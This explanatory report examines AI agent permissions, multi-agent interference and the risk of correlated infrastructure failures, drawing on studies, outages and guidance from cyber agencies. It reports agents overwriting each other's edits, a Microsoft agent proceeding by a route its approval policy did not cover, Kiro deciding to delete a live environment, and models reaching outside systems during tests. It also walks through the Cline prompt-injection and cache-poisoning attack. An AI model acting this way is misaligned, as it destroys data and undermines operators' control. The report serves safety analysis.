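Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This fits the judgement view, but Zhang and colleagues didn't randomly assign which agents asked, so more careful agents may just be more likely to ask.

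Agents can also damage each other's work even when each stays within its assignment. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests that required changes to the same code. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of cases. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, satisfied both in 16%. The rate was 26% when the agents were told about each other, but the difference could be due to chance.

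Taking turns helped a lot, but the second agent still overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs on these conflicting tasks. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often compared the other agent's edits with the request they themselves had been given, treated the edits as failed attempts at it, and replaced them.

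Narrower permissions wouldn't prevent this, because both agents need to edit the same lines. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of developers who run several agents, 11 of 14 participants split code and tasks so that their agents wouldn't touch each other's outputs. Dividing work this way is easier for one person with several agents than for a company where many people start agents independently.

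### Whether permissions can follow the task

The paper's fixed rule comes close to fitting permissions to tasks, which Kanchi asserts nobody can do at scale. The rule checks the current assignments and blocks changes to anything else. The agents' underlying permissions stay the same, as Kanchi points out, but a blocked request does no more damage than one the agent had no permission to send. The rule worked because the simulation had an accurate list of who owned what. A company with hundreds of agents would have to keep such a list correct from hour to hour.

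Limits work when they are set correctly. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, exposed five small models to planted instructions, such as a document telling an assistant to delete a file it should only summarize. Each request the models then made went to the same service, both under a broad credential and under credentials limited to the task. The service accepted 1,649 harmful requests under the broad credential. Under the limited ones, it accepted none and refused no request that the task permitted.

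Hagverdiyev wrote out the permitted actions for each task in advance, and any correctly enforced limit would have produced the result of zero. In an earlier trial, the limits allowed an agent to make the same legitimate payment twice.

Working out which permissions a task needs before it starts is harder. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tried to automate this for an invented company with six departments and 15 kinds of permission. For an agent that started with all 15, limits based on its department removed 27.9% of its access, with riskier permissions counting for more. Adding a small language model that read each task's description raised the figure to 84.4%. Both figures count every permission removed, even one that the task needed.

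With the language model added, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. At 1,000 similar tasks a day, about 230 would fail or wait for a person to grant more access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and rarely grant too much, and no version met both standards.

Noyan's permissions also name a kind of action, such as reading a database, but not which database. Limits like these wouldn't have stopped Kanchi's agents from interfering with each other, since an agent allowed to cancel its own jobs could also cancel the other agent's. Common standards have a similar weakness. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that an ordinary scope can let an agent make transfers, but can't restrict it to sending $100 to Bob. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), services also lack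 a widely adopted vocabulary for describing a task's purpose in a form they can enforce.

Per-task permissions are therefore achievable when someone can specify the task precisely, but they are still unreliable when software has to infer them from a sentence. Making credentials short-lived is easier, and Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends that they last only as long as the task, often a few minutes. But an agent can still make a mistake before they expire, as it can with Railway's one-hour tokens.

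### One agent for people with different rights

Permissions are harder to set when several people share one agent. Microsoft describes this problem in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in companies' cloud systems and can repair them. Some users are allowed only to view a system, while others are allowed to change it. If the agent acts with the same powers for everyone, someone with few rights can use it to restart a server they couldn't restart themselves. Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

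Shared memory can cause the same problem after a delay. A junior user could teach the agent something that affects what it does for an administrator days later. Microsoft therefore uses the caller's role to decide, before the model starts reasoning, which tools the agent gets, which servers it can reach and which memories it can read or write. The agent never has more authority than the caller, and may have less.

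As in KedgeFlow, the agent never holds a real credential. It gets a placeholder that works for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a placeholder for updating one code repository does not work for another. A separate program outside the agent's reach checks the request and swaps the placeholder for a short-lived credential. This counts against Kanchi's claim, because the system narrows access for every call without anyone rewriting the company's access rules.

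Microsoft still leaves part of the decision to people, though. Its agent can read without asking, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. The people who approve changes also check whether each action fits the task. Microsoft is developing a separate check that would let low-risk changes through, and calls this the least settled part of the design. It publishes no failure rates, so its account shows that such a system can run in production but not how well it works.

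One of Microsoft's own incidents, which it sums up as "Right authority, wrong action", shows why approval still matters. Microsoft had instructed an agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead by a route that the approval policy didn't cover.

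### The Cline release

Kanchi cites an incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent, as a real case of permissions that were broader than the task. Kanchi writes that an agent that sorted incoming bug reports shared credentials with the system that published new releases. But Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the sorting agent could read the code and edit bug reports, but had no permission to change the code. Willison (2026), summarizing the research that exposed the flaw, adds that the agent had no access to the publishing secrets.

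The two systems shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. Anyone could submit a bug report, and the agent could run commands while reading it. An outsider could therefore plant instructions in a report, use the agent to replace files in the cache, and wait for the release system to load those files. The release system held the publishing credentials. The agent's list of permissions omitted this connection through the cache, which a graph of what the agent could reach would include.

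Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published it on February 9. The company then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong publishing token, and the management page it used to check showed no active tokens. On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed an extra, harmless program and stayed up for about eight hours.

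Cline has since stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, and each release now carries proof of which automated job produced it. Publishing is a well-defined task, so it was well suited to having its own credentials. Cline also removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials. A short-lived credential wouldn't have been enough if the release system had kept loading files that the sorting agent could change, because an attacker's code would already have been running when the credential arrived.

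## Whether the damage could become catastrophic

Millions of people use Cline's tool, according to Kanchi, so whoever published the altered release could have reached far more computers than the PocketOS agent did. The extra program happened to be harmless. Most reported losses from agents have involved a single company or person, but an error or attack at a shared supplier could affect many at once.

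A reasonable threshold for catastrophic damage is that at least a million people lose a service they depend on for a month or more, with no adequate substitute, or permanently lose the records behind it. A national payment system that stayed down for six weeks would qualify, and so would the loss of every copy of a country's land register. A shorter outage could also qualify if many people died, for instance because emergency calls failed across a country.

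The exact numbers are arbitrary, but nothing described so far comes close to them. UniSuper's 647,000 members lost online services for nine days in an outage that did not involve AI. The only confirmed permanent loss caused by an agent was part of a personal website's database.

### Agents inside the large providers

People who expect worse damage point first to where agents now work. A mistake at a cloud provider could hurt the customers of every company it hosts, not just those of a single company like PocketOS. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, described agents as increasingly part of "mission-critical environments". CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* adds that agents able to act on networks are already inside critical infrastructure, and that most organizations give them more access than they can safely monitor.

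In December 2025, Amazon's own coding agent Kiro was involved in an interruption at AWS. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a Financial Times report that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

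The thirteen-hour interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Amazon said the tool had failed in one of the company's 39 regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted the company about the problem.

Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same trouble. This is compatible with the newspaper's account, since the access settings allowed Kiro to delete the environment but Kiro decided to do it. An ordinary script with the same access would have deleted the environment only if someone had programmed it to. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which limits both people and agents.

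Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another of the company's AI tools. According to The Decoder, one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening. Amazon calls the claim of a second event "entirely false", and no public evidence establishes which account is correct.

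In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that this reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it, but acknowledged that its systems had allowed a user's error "to have broader impact than it should have".

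### A million separate errors, or one shared error

The second argument is that many agents could make the same mistake at once. Most of the agents that deleted data in the reported cases ran on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. These models are popular, so their share of the cases doesn't show that they are especially error-prone, but a flaw in one of them could affect a great many companies.

Suppose a million companies each run one agent, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of deleting its company's database. The backups survive, and the hosting providers' staff can restore 1,000 databases a day in total.

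If the agents err independently, they delete an average of 100 databases a day (1,000,000 × 1/10,000). The standard deviation, which measures how much the daily count varies, is about 10 (the square root of 100), so the agents delete between 70 and 130 databases on almost every day. The staff can easily keep up, and each company has its data back within a day. At this rate, the agents take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to make a million errors.

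Suppose instead that the agents share one flaw, and that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something triggers it in all of them. The long-run average is still 100 deletions a day. But typically nothing happens for years, and then a million companies lose their databases on the same day. The staff need 1,000 days to restore them all.

| | Separate errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
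| Average deletions per day | 100 | 100 |
| Deletions on the worst day in 27 years | About 140 | Probably 0 or 1,000,000 |
| Longest wait for a restored database | 1 day | 1,000 days |
| Total time companies spend without data, per million deletions | At most 1 million days | About 500 million days |

The delay can also make the loss permanent. Amazon's RDS keeps automated backups for at most 35 days. If the companies' backups expire after that long, the staff will have restored only 35,000 databases by then, and the other 965,000 companies would lose their data for good unless the providers kept the backups longer. In the loss formula for a single company, u, the chance that nobody can restore its data, was fixed, but here it depends on how many other companies need help on the same day.

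Real errors would fall somewhere between these extremes. If n agents each have a daily chance p of making the error, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the daily total (the square of its standard deviation) is:

Variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With no correlation, this gives the standard deviation of 10. Among a million agents, a correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 1,000, which is ten times the average number of deletions.

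Copies of one model can make the same mistake. In the simulated software release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent in every episode of one condition, but in no episode of most other conditions. Its behavior depended on the circumstances, and a million companies give their agents different tasks, tools and permissions. The agents would need a common trigger for a flaw to cause damage everywhere on the same day.

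A model update could cause many losses at once, and so could a new version of a popular tool, or instructions that an attacker plants in a software package many companies use. Prisma's shadow-database feature wiped at least three unconnected databases in much the same way, though not on the same day. Attackers could also cause many losses at once without a shared flaw, since CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that they already use agents to target more organizations at greater speed.

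A flaw is also easier to fix when companies share a supplier. When users of GPT-5.6 Sol lost files, OpenAI could change the agent's instructions and checks for everyone without waiting for each company to act. That helps companies that haven't yet lost data, but a fix that takes a few hours is too late to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

Releasing an update in stages helps more. If a vendor in the example gave a flawed model to only 1% of companies and noticed the deletions before releasing it to more, 10,000 companies would lose their databases. The staff could restore all the databases in ten days, well before the backups expired. But this works only if the flaw appears during the first stage.

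### Railway's outage and the limits of shared recovery

Recovery depends on other companies too. Late on May 19, 2026 (UTC), Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account on which Railway ran its production systems. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe how this eventually cut off all of Railway's customers, including those whose software didn't run on Google's machines:

1. The suspension took down Railway's API, its control plane, its databases and the customer software it ran on Google Cloud.
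2. Software on Railway's own hardware and on AWS kept running. Users reached it through Railway's proxies, which find each program by looking it up in a routing table. The proxies got that table from the control plane on Google Cloud.
3. The proxies had saved copies of the table, but these began to expire within half an hour. Users then got error pages for software that was still running.
4. Google restored access to the account ten minutes after Railway identified the cause. But the disks, machines and network didn't come back with it, and each needed its own recovery. Traffic began flowing again about three hours later.
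5. Railway's systems then sent GitHub so many requests at once that GitHub started limiting them, which blocked some logins and software builds. Railway also had to release its own backlog of deployments gradually to avoid overloading its systems.

The outage lasted about eight hours. At least one customer's database was still down a week later, although that customer blamed Railway's AI agent.

There is no evidence that AI caused the suspension. Khanduri and De Arkland attribute it to an "automated action" by Google Cloud that affected many accounts, and they don't mention AI. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension, so AI can't be ruled out. But an agent that can suspend accounts could cause the same chain of failures with one mistaken request.

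Railway had prepared for smaller failures. Its databases ran in several availability zones, its network had redundant links between Google Cloud, AWS and its own hardware, and it had tested its control plane against the loss of several machines. These precautions didn't help because the control plane still depended on a single account. Railway now plans to spread its databases across AWS and its own hardware, and to keep Google Cloud only as a backup for the systems that carry customers' traffic.

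GitHub's limits were reasonable because they protected its service for other users. But they show that one company's recovery can run into another's limits, even when only one cloud host is recovering. If 50 hosts had been restarting that night, GitHub would have had far more requests to hold back.

Skilled help is scarce too. Staff at Railway and AWS worked with PocketOS and Grigorev individually, but neither company could do that for 10,000 customers on the same day. InfoQ reported that one Railway customer described an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. A few customers can do that, but if all the customers in a region tried it at once, they would compete for the same spare machines.

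### How providers keep failures small

The strongest counterargument is that large operators expect failures and build their systems to contain them. They divide services into regions, zones and cells, change one part at a time, and keep copies in several places. An error then has to cross many boundaries before it can take down a whole service for millions of people.

Physical failures often stay within such boundaries. In July 2026 a cooling failure interrupted three of Google's cloud services for 14 hours and 55 minutes, but Google Cloud (2026) lists the outage in a single zone, europe-west4-a. Customers who also ran their systems in another zone could switch to it. This is only modest evidence about how far damage by an agent would spread, because operators designed zones to contain physical faults.

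The Kiro interruption is more relevant, since an agent reportedly deleted something at a major provider and the effects stayed within one service and one region. But the region was one of AWS's two in mainland China, according to CRN, and AWS keeps those apart from its other regions, with separate customer accounts. The interruption therefore provides little evidence of how well the boundaries between the other regions would hold.

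Ordinary automation has done more damage at AWS than any known agent. Engadget contrasts the Kiro interruption with an earlier outage, in October 2025, which disrupted many well-known apps and which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software. Sceptics can fairly describe an agent as one more example of the powerful, fallible automation that providers have handled for years, though engineers can read a script before it runs and can't read an agent's actions in advance.

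Some failures can cross the boundaries meant to contain them. A customer's token or a provider's login system may work in every region. UniSuper kept its systems in two places, but both belonged to one subscription. A faulty software change can also cross every boundary if the operator installs it everywhere before anyone notices the fault.

Something like that may have happened at Microsoft on November 11, 2026, when email and other workplace tools failed around the world. Microsoft traced part of the trouble to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). A gradual release gives little protection against a defect that stays hidden for months. Microsoft said that neither AI nor agents had caused the outage.

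A cluster of other failures followed. On November 13 a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on November 16. The next day Apple and Marriott had technical problems, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network used for classified information.

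The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, though the cluster looked like a correlated failure. Their explanations for the outages also differed. With so many large systems running, a few will sometimes fail in the same week by chance.

AI may have contributed indirectly to one of the outages. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the NSA's systems had failed to restart after staff installed patches for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped find the flaws that the patches fixed. The NSA said only that the network went down during routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, AI can contribute to widespread failures without controlling any infrastructure, because thousands of organizations may rush to install the same patch within days, and a bad patch could break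 many of their systems at once.

| Outage | What stopped | How long | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | One cost-tracking service in one region | 13 hours | An agent reportedly deleted the environment; Amazon blames access settings |
| Railway, May 2026 | All customers' software | About 8 hours | None reported |
| Google Cloud, July 2026 | Three services in one zone | 14 hours 55 minutes | None; a cooling failure |
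| US flights, November 2026 | Departures nationwide | More than 4 hours | None reported |

The longest of these lasted less than 15 hours, and a month is nearly 50 times as long. Large providers also have the money and staff to repair almost anything they still have copies of. For an outage to last a month, something would probably have to damage the copies or the tools for restoring them, as well as the live systems.

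The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when r × T is about 3. Cloud computing has existed for roughly 20 years without a catastrophe, so rates up to 3/20, or 0.15 a year, are compatible with the record. Agents have had real authority over infrastructure for perhaps two years, so the same calculation gives a limit of 1.5 a year, which excludes very few plausible rates.

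Unlike a cooling failure, an agent may also test boundaries. Kanchi notes that Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed in July 2026 that models had reached other organizations' real systems during tests.

### What national cyber agencies advise

On May 1, 2026, the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. The agencies tell organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They warn that lapses in managing privileges can change the impact of a buggy agent "from minor to catastrophic".

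The agencies don't define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely it is, and they illustrate the risks with invented scenarios. In one, a small flaw makes several connected agents keep replanning and handing work to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some parts fail, and the agents start to produce false outputs that other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. The damage comes from how closely the agents depend on each other, as no single step is disastrous.

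To contain such failures, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains and preventing agents from changing the logs. They say system designers, not agents, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Until better standards exist, they want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes a shorter British version, in which the NCSC warns that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

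Companies already seem to be giving AI agents riskier tasks than the agencies currently advise. Amazon's engineers reportedly let Kiro change a live AWS service, and Microsoft sells an agent that can repair customers' cloud systems. This is a better reason for concern than the word "catastrophic".

The US government's national AI Action Plan also calls for planning to minimize the effect of AI system failures on critical services. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote the plan in slides for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

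In October, NIST, NSA and CISA gave more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. They recommend least privilege, ways to stop an agent quickly, and clean recovery baselines, meaning trusted versions of a system to restore from. They also advise designing security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. A boundary that has contained ordinary software errors for years might therefore fail against an agent if one setting is wrong.

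NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The agencies treat an agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions as instructed, so a tally based on this definition would leave out attacks like the one on Cline. The Kiro deletion is harder to classify because the access settings allowed it, but it might still have broken an implicit rule.

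The agencies also define near misses as events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but didn't. Near misses should be far more common than catastrophes, so recording them would let researchers learn from them without waiting for a disaster.

### What would change the odds

Several things would make a catastrophe look more likely:

- An agent's mistake takes down a major service in several regions at once.
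- Hundreds of unconnected companies suffer the same destructive error within a day of a model or tool update.
- A provider has so many databases to restore that some backups expire before staff get to them.
- An investigation finds that one agent's credentials could have deleted both a provider's live systems and its off-site copies.

The first would show that regional boundaries don't reliably contain agents, and the second would show that a common trigger can occur in practice. The last would be alarming even if the agent had never deleted anything.

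Other findings would point the opposite way. A provider could restore 10,000 customers' databases at once as a drill and publish how long it took. Railway could deliberately disconnect from Google Cloud and show that its customers' software stays reachable. Model vendors could report how many destructive flaws they caught while only a small share of customers had an update.

Providers could also count how often an agent's destructive error spreads beyond the region where it began. If none of 100 recorded errors spread, the true share that spreads would probably be below 3%, by the same reasoning as for the yearly rates. If none of 3,000 spread, it would probably be below 0.1%.
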